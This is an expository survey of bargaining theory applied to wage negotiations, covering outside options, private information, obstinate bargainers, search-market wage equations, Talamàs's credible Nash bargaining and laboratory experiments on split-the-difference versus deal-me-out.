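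Unlike the Nash solution, the result also depends on where zero is set. Fish and Stark acknowledge this and assume that both players agree on the threshold. If the threshold is a wage of 1, a candidate who mistakenly accepts 1.05 when the market would pay 1.7 loses 0.65 but does not count as a victim of blatant unfairness. A candidate who correctly believes the market pays 0.95, and gets 0.95, does count as one. The definition thus identifies low payoffs, whether or not a mistaken belief caused them.

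Fish and Stark grant that an equilibrium can be blatantly unfair even when the firm's beliefs are correct. Suppose the market would pay the candidate 0.8, everyone knows it, and the firm offers 0.8. In another self-confirming equilibrium, the firm wrongly believes that the candidate could get 1.5 and pays that. They reply that the unfairness of the first outcome doesn't make the second one fair, and that the better response may be to change the market.

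They also grant that the choice of equilibrium concept can change whether a wage counts as blatantly unfair. If the firm's outside option is 1.9, a wage of 1.5 is also a Nash equilibrium outcome, but it rests on the candidate's empty threat to refuse anything less. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium pays 0.8, so under that stricter concept no better equilibrium exists and a wage of 0.8 would not count as blatantly unfair.

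A version with many candidates has a further limit. Suppose a firm is the only employer, has fewer jobs than applicants and offers each applicant either 1.5 or nothing. No allocation of the jobs is blatantly unfair, even though those without a job get −1, because one person can get a job only if another loses one. Fish and Stark consider this the natural setting for the existing group tests, but add that changing such a market by policy might be better than applying the tests.

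### Outside options known only to their holder

In many negotiations, the candidate knows exactly what the market would pay and the firm does not. Suppose the firm's outside option is worth 0.1, as before, and the candidate's is worth either 0.3 or 0.7. If the firm knew which, split-the-difference would give wages of 1.6 and 1.8 respectively, but if it has to ask, every candidate will claim that theirs is worth 0.7.

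The firm could discourage false claims by sometimes breaking off talks with candidates who claim an alternative of 0.7. A candidate whose real alternative is 0.3 gets 0.6 by being honest. Claiming 0.7 brings 0.8 if the talks succeed and 0.3 if they fail, so the firm must break off at least 40% of these talks to remove the gain from lying. This works because a candidate who lies loses 0.5 when talks fail, while one whose alternative really is 0.7 loses only 0.1. But each breakdown with a candidate who truthfully claims 0.7 also destroys a net surplus of 0.2.

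Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, prove that this conflict is general. In their model, both sides know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them and that some agreement is better than none, but each side's disagreement payoff is private. They study mechanisms, which are rules that choose an outcome based on what the two sides report about their outside options, and require that neither side can gain by lying. These mechanisms cover a wide range of bargaining procedures, because any equilibrium of a procedure in which people bluff or stay silent corresponds to a mechanism in which they report honestly.

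Their main theorem concerns a straight frontier, like the one in the hiring game. If every combination of outside options is possible and the mechanism always leads to an efficient agreement, each side's expected payoff must be the same whatever its outside option. In the numerical case, a firm that never wants to lose a worthwhile candidate has to pay both kinds of candidate the same wage, at least 1.7. A candidate with the weaker alternative then gains 0.4 over the market without having to claim anything.

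If the two outside options are statistically independent and agreement is certain, a false claim about an outside option carries no risk, because nobody ever takes one. Any extra pay for a good alternative would therefore go to every candidate who claimed to have one.

It is less obvious why the theorem also holds when the outside options are related. When workers are scarce, for example, candidates tend to have good alternatives and firms poor ones. A firm with a poor alternative would then have some reason to believe a candidate who claims a good one. Van Damme and Lang themselves found this intuition appealing before proving it wrong. Their proof treats the reports as moves in a game:

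1. If agreement is always efficient, the two payoffs add up to 1 whatever the parties report. One side can gain only at the other's expense.
2. In a game of this kind, each side has a way of reporting that guarantees it a certain average payoff, called the value of the game. The two values add up to 1.
3. Candidates can use this way of reporting whatever their outside option, so none of them expects less than the candidate's value.
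4. If some candidates expected more, the candidate's average payoff would be above that value, and the firm's would be below its own value. The firm could prevent that by changing how it reports. So every candidate expects exactly the same payoff, and by the same reasoning so does every firm.

The theorem can fail if both sides know that exactly one of them has a good outside option. A mechanism can then keep them honest by threatening to cancel the deal if both claim to have one. Honest reports never conflict, so the deal is never cancelled. The theorem can also fail with three or more parties, or if the frontier is curved and each side has at least three possible outside options.

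Payoffs can also depend on outside options if the parties accept a small risk of breakdown. But with a 1% risk in the example above, the firm could pay candidates who claim the better alternative only about 0.004 more than the others. A larger difference would again give every candidate a reason to claim the better alternative.

The theorem is a particular problem for split-the-difference, which gives both sides the same gain over their outside options. If a candidate must gain the same amount whether their alternative is worth 0.3 or 0.7, their payoff must be 0.4 higher with the better alternative. The only way to stop candidates with the weaker alternative from claiming the stronger one is to send everyone who claims it to the market. Van Damme and Lang show that, when outside options are independent and neither side has money to transfer beyond the surplus itself, requiring equal expected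 gains leaves both sides with only their outside options.

Private information about risk aversion has a similar effect. In van Damme and Lang's opening example, two people must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If they know each other's attitudes to risk, the standard theories give the more cautious player a larger chance of winning, because that player values the certain 25 cents more relative to a gamble on the dollar. If those attitudes are private and both players are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, the coin toss is the only symmetric rule that always reaches an efficient agreement.

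Efficient agreement isn't always possible. Suppose the firm's outside option is worth either 0.1 or 0.4 and the candidate's either 0.3 or 0.7, but the two high values never occur together. The match is then always worth making, but no single split suits everyone, because some candidates need at least 0.7 and some firms need at least 0.4. Van Damme and Lang prove that, in such cases, no mechanism can both lead to an efficient agreement for every possible pair of reports and make each party at least as well off as walking away. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel find that when private information is dispersed and parties can veto any deal that gives them less than their outside option, some inefficiency is inevitable, however the outside options are related.

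Van Damme and Lang conclude that the familiar advice to improve one's best alternative before negotiating is incomplete, because a better alternative may bring no benefit if the other side can't observe it. A candidate with a written offer can avoid this problem by showing it to the firm. In a test game in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), players can reveal whether their outside offer is high or low without revealing its exact value.

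The theorem allows wages in real negotiations to be related to private outside options. These negotiations do break down, and the risk of a breakdown makes some claims believable.

### Pretending to be inflexible

A party can also hide how flexible it is. In bargaining theory, an obstinate party demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 that even a small chance of meeting such a party leads flexible bargainers to pretend to be obstinate in the hope that the other side will give in, which delays agreement.

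Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, found that outside options can remove the reason to pretend to be obstinate. If leaving is better than accepting the obstinate party's demand, the game has a unique equilibrium in which ordinary bargainers reveal as soon as possible that they are not obstinate. They reach a similar conclusion when only one side has an outside option, or when the option becomes available only later.

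*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports an experiment in which two players make alternating offers with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Without obstinate players, the first proposer would keep a share of 0.53, as in Rubinstein's game. Obstinate players insist on 0.70, leaving the other side 0.30.

Suppose a firm insists on keeping 0.70 of the surplus, which means a wage of 1.30. A candidate with no alternative who becomes convinced that the firm will never move should accept, since 0.30 is better than nothing. An ordinary firm can therefore profit by imitating a firm that never moves. But a candidate who can get one third of the surplus elsewhere will leave rather than accept 0.30, so an ordinary firm facing that candidate does better by offering 0.47 at once.

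An outside option of one third is too small to affect the wage under the outside option principle, but here it still helps the candidate by making the firm's pretence unprofitable. This protection is only partial. In Example 1, where the market offers the candidate 0.3, a firm gains nothing by pretending that it will never pay more than 1.25, but it could still gain by pretending that it will never pay more than 1.35, because the candidate would rather accept 0.35 than leave.

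Heggedal and colleagues tested this with computer players that always demanded 70%, and told participants how common these players were. An outside option sharply reduced both imitation and delay. Without computer players, it reduced delay but had no effect on imitation, although some participants were stubborn of their own accord. The prediction about imitation seems to require that people share a belief about what an inflexible bargainer would demand, which is hard to ensure in real hiring. Participants also left more often than the theory predicts, sometimes giving up money to avoid an unequal deal. These exits cancelled out the benefit of faster agreement, so the outside option didn't make bargaining more efficient overall.

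### Hidden offers and stubbornness together

*Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) combines private outside options with a small chance that either side is obstinate. A seller without an outside option bargains with a buyer who alone knows their value for the good and their outside option. In hiring, the firm can be the seller and the candidate the buyer. The price is then the share of the surplus that the firm keeps, and the value of the good is the whole unit being divided.

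If obstinate types are very rare but could make almost any demand, the outcome is roughly what it would be if the firm could make one final offer, but with a limit on how much it could keep. The limit is half the surplus or the candidate's lowest possible outside option, whichever is larger. The candidate either accepts or leaves immediately. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), the published version, has the same result.

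If the candidate's outside option is 0.3 or 0.7 and the firm's is zero, the firm can keep at most 0.5. It can offer 1.5, which only candidates with the weaker outside option accept, or 1.7, which both kinds accept. Offering 1.5 earns the firm more on average if more than 60% of candidates have the weaker option. If the firm could make a final offer without this limit, it could offer those candidates as little as 1.3.

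When the outside option is known, the model gives almost the same wage as the outside option principle. When it is private, the firm makes everyone the same offer, and a candidate's alternative affects only whether they accept, so some worthwhile matches fail. In Fanning's example, a seller faces buyers whose outside options are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller keeps half the surplus, and half of the buyers leave, although nearly all of them would have gained from some deal.

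Fanning also qualifies Compte and Jehiel's result, which assumes that obstinate parties always offer less than the other side's outside option. When obstinate parties can also make more generous demands, ordinary bargainers do imitate them, even if such parties are extremely rare.

The result depends on both sides being able to make proposals. Fanning summarises earlier work by Board and Pycia, according to which the uninformed side, here the firm, can stick to any opening offer it likes if only it can make proposals. A candidate who stayed for a second round would show that staying was better than leaving, and the firm would then improve its offer no further than it had to. At least some of those who stayed would end up with no more than their outside option, and later than if they had left at once, so they would leave in the first round. The same reasoning applies to whoever remains. Fanning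 notes an odd implication of the model, which is that no candidates would come to the interview if they already knew their alternatives and could take them beforehand.

Using an outside option can also reveal information to later bargaining partners. *Gambling Reputation* studies a long-lived player who bargains with a series of short-lived ones, as a large employer does with successive applicants. The long-lived player may repeatedly choose an inefficient outside option to build a reputation that makes later partners give in. A firm that turns to the market after a candidate refuses may therefore be trying to get later candidates to accept its terms.

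Outside offers may also result from hidden effort. Che, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Selling Mechanisms with Endogenous Seller Outside Offers*, study a seller who can secretly work to find a better offer after the buyer reports how much the good is worth to them. Under the best mechanism, the seller has less incentive to search when the buyer reports a higher value. If a job candidate is the seller, a firm that reports valuing the candidate highly gives them less reason to look for a rival offer.

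## When the outside option is itself a bargained wage

A single firm and candidate can take the market wage as given. But the wage a candidate would get elsewhere usually comes from bargaining with another firm, where the candidate may point to what the first firm would pay. To find the going wage, we have to apply a theory of bargaining to every pair at once and look for a wage that bargaining would produce when candidates expect that same wage elsewhere.

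### Many identical jobs

Suppose every match in the market produces one unit of surplus and every pair bargains in the same way. A candidate who walks out can look for another job on the usual terms, but the search takes time and may fail. Let φ, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the going share that a candidate can still expect after leaving. If candidates elsewhere get *s*, this candidate's outside option is *a* = φ*s*. A firm that loses its candidate gets nothing, so *b* = 0.

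Under split-the-difference, the candidate gets (1 + *a*)/2. Since this pair is like every other, its share must also be *s*:

*s* = (1 + φ*s*)/2, which gives *s* = 1/(2 − φ).

Under the outside option principle, the candidate gets half the surplus unless leaving is worth more than that. If everyone else gets half, leaving is worth only φ/2, so the candidate cannot credibly threaten to leave and gets half for every φ below 1.

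| Fraction of the going share kept after leaving, φ | Share under split-the-difference | Share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The split-the-difference column rises steeply because of feedback between pairs. Suppose φ goes from 0 to 0.8. If other candidates still got 0.50, this candidate's outside option would be 0.40 and the share would be 0.70. But the others' shares also rise to 0.70, which raises this candidate's outside option to 0.56 and the share to 0.78. The next round raises the share to 0.81, and it settles at 0.83. Two fifths of the increase comes from the response of other pairs.

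At φ = 0.8, a windfall that improves one candidate's outside option by 0.1 raises that candidate's share by 0.05. If the same windfall reaches every candidate, each share rises by 0.083. A researcher who compares two workers in the same market would therefore measure a smaller effect than one who compares the same market at two dates, even if every pair splits the surplus equally.

The feedback works in the other direction if firms make final offers. Each firm then pays exactly what its candidate could get by leaving, so *s* = φ*s*, and for any φ below 1 the only solution is *s* = 0. With φ = 0.99, a firm whose rivals give candidates 0.50 can offer 0.495, the rivals can then offer slightly less than that, and the share falls toward zero. This is the Diamond paradox again. *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics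 prize, describes Peter Diamond's original version, in which shops set prices and customers pay a cost to visit another shop. Every shop charges the monopoly price, however small that cost is.

Firms can usually look for someone else too. If a firm that loses its candidate keeps a fraction ψ of the usual firm's share, then *b* = ψ(1 − *s*), and split-the-difference gives

*s* = (1 − ψ)/(2 − φ − ψ).

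When φ and ψ are both 0.8, the share is back to one half. If φ stays at 0.8, the share is 0.71 when ψ is 0.5 and 0.33 when ψ is 0.9. As search becomes quick for both sides, φ and ψ approach 1, and the share depends on how fast each side finds a partner relative to the other. A candidate who meets firms twice as often as firms meet candidates gets two thirds. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky reached this kind of result in 1985 using a steady-state market in which pairs meet at random and exchange offers.

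### The wage equation of the search model

Labour economists usually study this feedback in the Diamond–Mortensen–Pissarides model, named after the three economists who shared the 2010 prize. Its wage equation, which Braun derives from the weighted Nash solution, is

*w* = β*p* + (1 − β)*rU*.

Here *w* is pay per period in money, not a point on the scale from 0 to 3. The worker has bargaining weight β and produces *p* per period. *U* is the present value of being unemployed, including the wages of future jobs, and *r* is the interest rate, so *rU* is the steady income worth as much as being unemployed.

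The chance of finding a job enters through *rU*. Let *z* be income while unemployed, such as benefits, *h* the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs, *d* the rate at which jobs end, and *E* the present value of having a job. Then:

- unemployed: *rU* = *z* + *h*(*E* − *U*)
- employed: *rE* = *w* − *d*(*E* − *U*)

An unemployed worker has *z* now and a chance *h* of gaining *E* − *U*. An employed worker has the wage and a chance *d* of losing the same amount. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *E* − *U* = (*w* − *rU*)/(*r* + *d*), and putting that back into the first equation gives

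*rU* = (1 − φ)*z* + φ*w*, where φ = *h*/(*h* + *r* + *d*).

The worker's outside option is therefore a weighted average of benefits and the going wage, and φ plays the same role as in the example with identical jobs. The value of φ is high when workers find jobs quickly and keep them long.

Suppose the monthly rates are *h* = 36%, *d* = 3.6% and *r* = 0.4%, so φ = 0.9. If the worker produces 1, benefits are 0.4 and the worker's bargaining weight β is one half, the wage is about 0.95. If the job-finding rate *h* halves, φ falls to 0.82 and the wage to 0.91. Benefits matter less here because unemployment is short. Holding job-finding chances fixed, raising benefits by 0.1 raises the wage by only 0.009. With β at 0.1 instead of one half, the same increase in benefits raises the wage by 0.047, so the predicted effect of a benefit reform depends heavily on the bargaining weight.

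Job-finding chances are not fixed, however, because firms decide how many vacancies to open. Let θ be the number of vacancies per unemployed worker, which economists call labour market tightness, and let *c* be the cost per period of keeping a vacancy open. Firms open vacancies until another one would earn nothing, which is why the firm's outside option is zero in this model. The wage equation then becomes

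*w* = (1 − β)*z* + β(*p* + *c*θ).

The term *c*θ is what firms spend on vacancies per unemployed worker. When θ is high, workers find jobs quickly and firms wait a long time for applicants, and both push the wage up.

Higher productivity leads firms to open more vacancies, which raises θ. The rise in θ pushes up the wage and offsets much of the extra profit. Hall and Milgrom's delay model removes this feedback. In the Nash bargaining model, higher unemployment benefits also raise the wage, so firms open fewer vacancies and unemployment rises.

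The bargaining weight therefore affects the number of jobs as well as the division of surplus. A person who searches harder makes it harder for other job seekers to find work and easier for firms to fill vacancies, but takes neither effect into account. For these effects to cancel out, β must equal the percentage increase in hires that follows from a 1% increase in the number of job seekers, a condition due to Arthur Hosios and reported by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Nash's axioms do not guarantee that β has this value.

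### Outside options that support themselves

At φ = 1, a candidate loses nothing by leaving, and the outside option principle no longer determines a single share. If every other firm gives candidates a share of 0.9, this firm must match it, so 0.9 is an equilibrium. The same is true of any other share of at least one half.

In *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, Talamàs (2019) illustrates the problem using the example of business-school graduates who can work on Wall Street or Main Street. They ask Wall Street firms for a certain wage because Main Street firms pay it, but Main Street firms pay it only because Wall Street firms do. Graduates can truthfully cite the other street's wage in either negotiation, even though nothing about the jobs themselves supports it.

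Talamàs resolves the circularity with a credibility condition. A person's payoff must be the most they can justify by Nash bargaining in some match, given that everyone else in that match gets at least their own payoff. The disagreement point is what each person would get alone. Other people's outside options act as minimum payoffs, as under the outside option principle, but nobody may appeal to their own. A graduate who claims 0.9 does not meet this condition, because bargaining with either kind of firm on its own would give the graduate one half.

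This condition follows from an explicit game. In each period, one person of each type is in the market, and one of them, chosen at random, proposes a match and a division of its surplus. If the other person refuses, everyone waits for the next period, but each has a small chance of having to leave the market for good. New arrivals replace those who leave. Talamàs proves that as the risk of having to leave approaches zero, the equilibrium payoffs converge to the only ones that meet the credibility condition.

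Talamàs's main example is a city where chefs and cooks look for partners to run restaurants. Each can team up with a maître, who runs a high-end dining room, or with an ordinary manager. The partnerships produce these amounts, in dollars:

| | With a maître | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | 100 | 80 |
| Cook | 60 | 50 |

The payoffs follow one match at a time:

1. Chefs and maîtres are each other's best partners. Neither can credibly threaten to go elsewhere, since an even split with anyone else would give a chef 40 and a maître 30. They split 100 evenly and get 50 each.
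2. A manager's best partner is a chef. An even split of 80 would give the chef 40, but the chef can get 50 from a maître, so the manager has to offer 50 and keeps 30.
3. A cook who teams up with a manager has to offer 30, which leaves 20. A maître would require 50 out of 60 and leave the cook only 10. Cooks therefore get 20.

These are the limiting payoffs. If each person has a 2% chance of having to leave after each period, chefs and maîtres will accept no less than 48, managers no less than 29, and cooks no less than 19.

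Many other sets of payoffs look stable but depend on circular justifications. Suppose chefs get 60, maîtres 40, cooks 30 and managers 20. Given what the others demand, nobody can do better with a different partner. A chef can truthfully tell a maître that a manager would leave the chef 60. But managers settle for 20 only because chefs demand 60, and chefs could justify no more than 50 without appealing to their own alternatives.

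### Why changes spread downwards

Talamàs sorts the matches into tiers. Chefs and maîtres form the first tier, because no outside option affects how they split the surplus. The chefs' payoff there determines what managers get in the second tier, and the managers' payoff determines what cooks get in the third. The next table shows the payoffs when one partnership at a time becomes more productive by 4.

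| Change | Chefs | Maîtres | Managers | Cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Chef and maître produce 104 | 52 | 52 | 28 | 22 |
| Chef and manager produce 84 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| Cook and manager produce 54 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 24 |
| Cook and maître produce 64 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

An improvement at the top affects everyone. Managers have to pay more for a chef, which leaves them worse off, so cooks can get a manager for less. Cooks keep all the gains from an improvement at the bottom, because managers can still get exactly 30 from chefs. Chefs are unaffected because they would not leave a maître for a manager before or after it. Under split-the-difference, changes could also spread upwards, since even an alternative that nobody would take affects the wage.

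The rule holds only for small changes. If a cook and a manager together produced 70, an even split would give the manager 35, more than they would get with a chef. Managers would then no longer depend on chefs, and managers and cooks would each get 35.

In a job market where workers and firms differ only in skill, the theory implies that the wages of more skilled workers can affect those of less skilled workers, but not the reverse. Talamàs considers this broadly consistent with the view that bargaining matters more for high-skill wages.

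The result depends on Nash's solution. The first step requires two types who are each other's best partners, and such a pair may not exist if preferences run in a circle, with A preferring B, B preferring C and C preferring A. Equal sharing rules this out, because a circle would require AB to produce more than AC, BC more than AB, and AC more than BC, which is impossible. Nash's solution rules out such circles even when people differ in their attitudes to risk. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't always rule them out, and the credibility condition may then leave several possible outcomes.

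In the third tier, the cooks keep everything they add, which is good for investment. Elliott and Talamas (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for Price Taking in Matching Markets*, call people price takers if their investments do not change what their potential partners get. A price taker has the right incentive to invest, unlike the candidate in the holdup game, who loses the whole return to the firm. Elliott and Talamas give conditions under which everyone in a market with steady entry becomes a price taker as players grow patient.

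### Markets with few participants

In Talamàs's city, a chef whose talks with one maître fail soon meets another, but in a small market a failed negotiation can change what everyone else will pay. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (Rong and Tang, 2026) studies this when people can deal only with those they are connected to. In one example, four people stand in a line and each can match only with a neighbour. In hiring terms, firm A can hire only candidate B, while firm C can hire either B or candidate D. Each match produces 1, so the efficient arrangement is for A to hire B and C to hire D.

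An older rule, the balanced outcome, sets a person's outside option at what they could keep after tempting someone else's partner away, with all other payoffs held fixed. It gives A and D one third each, and B and C two thirds. Candidate B could offer firm C its current two thirds and keep one third. B gets that third plus half of the remaining two thirds, which B splits evenly with A, for a total of two thirds. But C gets two thirds only because it can threaten to hire B, so each threat depends on the other.

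Rong and Tang ask instead what would happen if the talks between A and B really failed. Firm C would then have two candidates for one job, and competition with D would leave B with nothing. Neither A nor B has a credible outside option, so they split evenly. The same reasoning applies to C and D, so each of the four gets one half.

This holds more generally when every match produces the same amount. A firm and candidate who are matched in every efficient arrangement split the surplus evenly. Other pairs may divide it in any way that gives nobody a reason to switch partners. If two candidates compete for a single firm, the only such division gives the firm the whole surplus.

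These solutions leave out the order of offers, which matters when the outside option is another negotiation. Abreu and Manea study a seller with two possible buyers. The equivalent in hiring is a candidate with two possible employers, where the work is worth 1 to the first and 0.7 to the second. In each round the candidate chooses a firm to negotiate with, and either the candidate or that firm is picked at random to make an offer. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, then as the players become patient, the candidate almost always works for the first firm at a wage of 0.7, as if the second firm's 0.7 were a fixed outside option.

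If behaviour may depend on earlier rounds, any price from 0.5 to 1 can be an equilibrium outcome. The price can fall below 0.7 if everyone expects the candidate to return to the same firm almost every time talks there fail, because the firms then hardly compete. The price can rise towards 1 if everyone expects the candidate to respond to a refusal by spending several rounds in pointless talks with the second firm. The first firm pays more to avoid this delay, and after a refusal the candidate would keep up the talks because returning early would lead to a worse deal.

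The range of possible prices is narrower when the candidate meets firms by chance instead of choosing which one to talk to. The price can then approach 1 but cannot fall below 0.6. If the work is worth only 0.4 to the second firm, the price is 0.5 in every equilibrium with chance meetings, but can be anything from 0.5 to 1 if the candidate chooses. Abreu and Manea restore the outside option principle by ruling out the two unusual expectations, that a failed negotiation makes the same firm far more likely to get the candidate and that the candidate approaches a firm hoping to be refused.

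### Equal candidates, unequal wages

Even in a large market with steady entry, identical candidates can end up with different wages. In Kamp and Fish's market, firms and candidates meet at random, a coin toss decides who proposes first, and the two sides take turns making offers. After any refusal, either side can break off talks and return to the market. Every match produces the same unit surplus, and newcomers replace those who leave the market.

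There are two groups of candidates, and they differ only in the strategies that they and the firms use with each other. A firm meets a candidate from group 1 with probability *p* and one from group 2 otherwise. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the firm's average share with each group, so the candidates get 1 − *v*₁ and 1 − *v*₂. As before, δ is the discount factor. The number τ describes how well people do after leaving. Kamp and Fish's Theorem 1 says that if τ ≤ δ²/(1 + δ), any shares between 0 and 1 that meet the following conditions are the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium:

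- *v*₁ and *v*₂ are each at most (1 + δ − 2τ)/(2(1 − τ))
- *v*₁ ≥ (1 − δ + 2τ(1 − *p*)*v*₂)/(2(1 − τ*p*))
- *v*₂ ≥ (1 − δ + 2τ*pv*₁)/(2(1 − τ(1 − *p*)))

Take δ = 0.9, τ = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5. The theorem applies, since δ²/(1 + δ) is about 0.43. A firm can get at most 1.3/1.4, or 0.93, from either group. If it gets that much from group 2, its share with group 1 can be as low as 0.22 under the second condition. Candidates in group 2 then get about 0.07 and those in group 1 about 0.78, for wages of 1.07 and 1.78. An even split for everyone is also an equilibrium, as is a share of 0.07 for every candidate.

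The outside options are too small to explain the gap directly. In this equilibrium, leaving is worth 0.23 to a candidate in group 1, 0.02 to one in group 2 and 0.17 to a firm. Under the outside option principle, none of these would matter. The gap comes from the rule, studied by Ponsatí and Sákovics, that either side may leave after any refusal.

A candidate in group 2 who gets to propose first asks for only 0.12. If the candidate asked for more, the firm would refuse and offer about 0.02 in the next period. The candidate would accept because the firm would otherwise leave. The firm would be willing to leave because it expects the candidate's next proposal to give it no more than the market does. In group 1 the expectations favour the candidate. A candidate who hears an offer below 0.73 refuses it and asks for 0.81 in the next period, and the firm agrees. Every threat is credible and, unlike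 in Fish and Stark's equilibria with mistaken beliefs, everyone is right about everyone else's outside option.

Kamp and Fish call τ a cost of returning to the market, but in their appendix a person's outside option is τ times their average payoff in the market. So τ = 0.3 means that someone who leaves keeps 30% of that payoff and loses 70%, and a higher τ means that they lose less by leaving. τ is the same quantity as φ in the example with identical jobs.

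This reverses the meaning of some results. The largest possible gap between the two groups is (δ − τ)/(1 − τ*p*), which falls as τ rises. With the other numbers unchanged, it is 0.90 at τ = 0, 0.71 at τ = 0.3 and 0.63 at τ = 0.4. Someone who read τ as a cost would conclude that making it harder to change partners reduces inequality, when in the model it increases inequality. The theorem also requires τ to be below one half, so it covers only markets in which people who leave lose more than half of what they could expect there. It does not apply to a market with quick job-finding, such as the one with φ = 0.9.

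Kamp and Fish suggest that such expectations might arise from norms, for instance if women are expected not to negotiate. They argue that giving everyone equal resources may not remove the gap, since resources were equal to begin with.

Their learning algorithm is applied to a simpler game, with no market to return to. With one round, the candidate's share settles at the lowest of three starting values: the firm's first offer, the least the candidate first accepts, and a reference value built into the candidate's algorithm. With two rounds and δ = 0.9, a firm that starts by offering one half can end up giving one candidate 1/16 and another 15/16, even though the candidates differ only in how they started out. The algorithm requires information about what every alternative strategy would have earned, which real candidates seldom find out.

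### One outcome or many

Talamàs finds one outcome where Kamp and Fish find many, although both assume that newcomers replace those who leave. Talamàs's restriction to strategies that ignore past play does not explain the difference, because with matches of only two people, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game already has such strategies.

The two games differ in what can follow a refusal. In Talamàs's game, people leave the market only by chance, so nobody can threaten to walk out, and after a refusal the next proposer can approach anyone. In Kamp and Fish's game, the same two people face each other again, and either can leave. If both expect one of them to give way, that person has good reason to do so. Nothing about the candidates determines who that is, so many outcomes are possible. In Talamàs's game, by contrast, two groups of candidates with the same output, the same attitude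 to risk and the same chance of proposing must get the same payoff.

In an earlier version of the paper, Talamàs explains that steady entry also reduces the number of equilibria, because it makes delay less useful as a bargaining tactic. In Abreu and Manea's model, the candidate faces the same two firms throughout, and delay can raise the price even though nobody can walk out.

Firms in Kamp and Fish's model also can't choose whom they meet. In the numerical example, a firm gets 0.93 from a candidate in group 2 and 0.22 from an equally productive candidate in group 1. If a firm that left could be sure of meeting a candidate from group 2 next, leaving would be worth 0.3 × 0.93, or 0.28, instead of 0.17. That is more than the 0.22 it gets from group 1, so candidates in that group would have to accept less than 0.78. Employers in most labour markets have some choice over whom they approach,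 which narrows the range of wages, but they and their candidates can also walk away at any time, which widens it.

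## Laboratory tests of the rival predictions

In a bargaining experiment, the experimenter, rather than the market, sets the outside options. Two people try to divide a sum of money, and each gets a fixed amount if they fail to agree. Both usually know these amounts. The experimenter can change one of them, keep everything else the same and measure how much the agreed split changes.

Experimenters usually call the outside option principle "deal-me-out". The table shows how a player's share should change under each rule when a disagreement payoff rises by one unit, assuming two equally patient players who can exchange offers quickly.

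| Whose disagreement payoff rises | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own, when neither side would get more than half | +0.5 | 0 |
| The other side's, when neither side would get more than half | −0.5 | 0 |
| The player's own, when it is already above half | +0.5 | +1 |
| The other side's, when the player's own is above half | −0.5 | 0 |

### Choosing to leave and having to leave

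Binmore, Shaked and Sutton set the two rules against each other in *An Outside Option Experiment*. Deal-me-out predicted the agreements well compared with split-the-difference.

People who split everything evenly by custom, unless that would leave one of them worse off, would also appear to follow deal-me-out, even if they knew nothing about credible threats.

The custom and the theory make different predictions once the experimenter changes how talks end. *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991) compares voluntary exit with forced breakdown. With the payoffs of Example 1, strategic theory predicts a wage of 1.5 if leaving is voluntary and 1.6 if a small risk of forced breakdown is the only reason to agree. Under the custom, the wage would be 1.5 in both cases.

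Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the same features in a larger experiment on alternating offers, summarised in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017). The experiment used two settings for each of five features: the discount factor, the probability of breakdown, the second mover's outside option, the right to opt out and the identity of the first mover. This made 32 versions of the game with 16 different predicted outcomes. Demands and payoffs responded between 48% and 88% as much as predicted, depending on the measure. These percentages pool all five features, so they don't show how much of the response came from the way talks could end.

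### How far agreements move

Later experiments varied disagreement payoffs over many values to measure directly how strongly agreed payoffs respond to them. In most of these experiments, talks fail because demands clash or time runs out, so the theory supports split-the-difference. Under that rule, a player's agreed payoff rises by 0.5 for each unit added to their own disagreement payoff and falls by 0.5 for each unit added to the other side's, so the sizes of the two effects sum to 1.

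The combined response is useful because several complications leave it unchanged. If one side has more bargaining weight, the two effects become 1 − β and β, which still add to 1. Anbarci and Feltovich note that the total also stays at 1 if players have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they have. Under the other standard form, constant relative risk aversion, the total is at least 1. A combined response well below 1 is therefore hard to explain by risk aversion or unequal bargaining weight.

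In an experiment published in 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich drew each player's disagreement payoff at random in every round, from 5% to 45% of the sum to be divided. Some pairs played Nash's demand game, in which both players make a single demand at the same time. Others played an unstructured game, in which either player could propose any division at any time before a deadline. In the demand game, a player's demand rose by about 0.2 for each unit of their own disagreement payoff and fell by slightly less for each unit of the other player's, for a combined response of about 0.4. In unstructured bargaining, both effects were about 0.3, for a combined response of about 0.6.

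Nobody in that experiment could get more than half the sum by failing to agree, so an even split never cost anyone money. An even split could cost a player money in the 2017 experiment, in which 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, participants spent five minutes using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their disagreement payoff. One member of each pair had shorter strings and so usually earned the higher disagreement payoff. In 24% of pairs, one player's disagreement payoff was above £5.

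| | Simultaneous demands | Unstructured bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agreed | 62% | 80% |
| Even splits among agreements, no payoff above half | 54% | 42% |
| Even splits among agreements, one payoff above half | 5% | 8% |
| Combined response in agreements, no payoff above half | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Combined response in agreements, one payoff above half | 0.72 | 0.87 |

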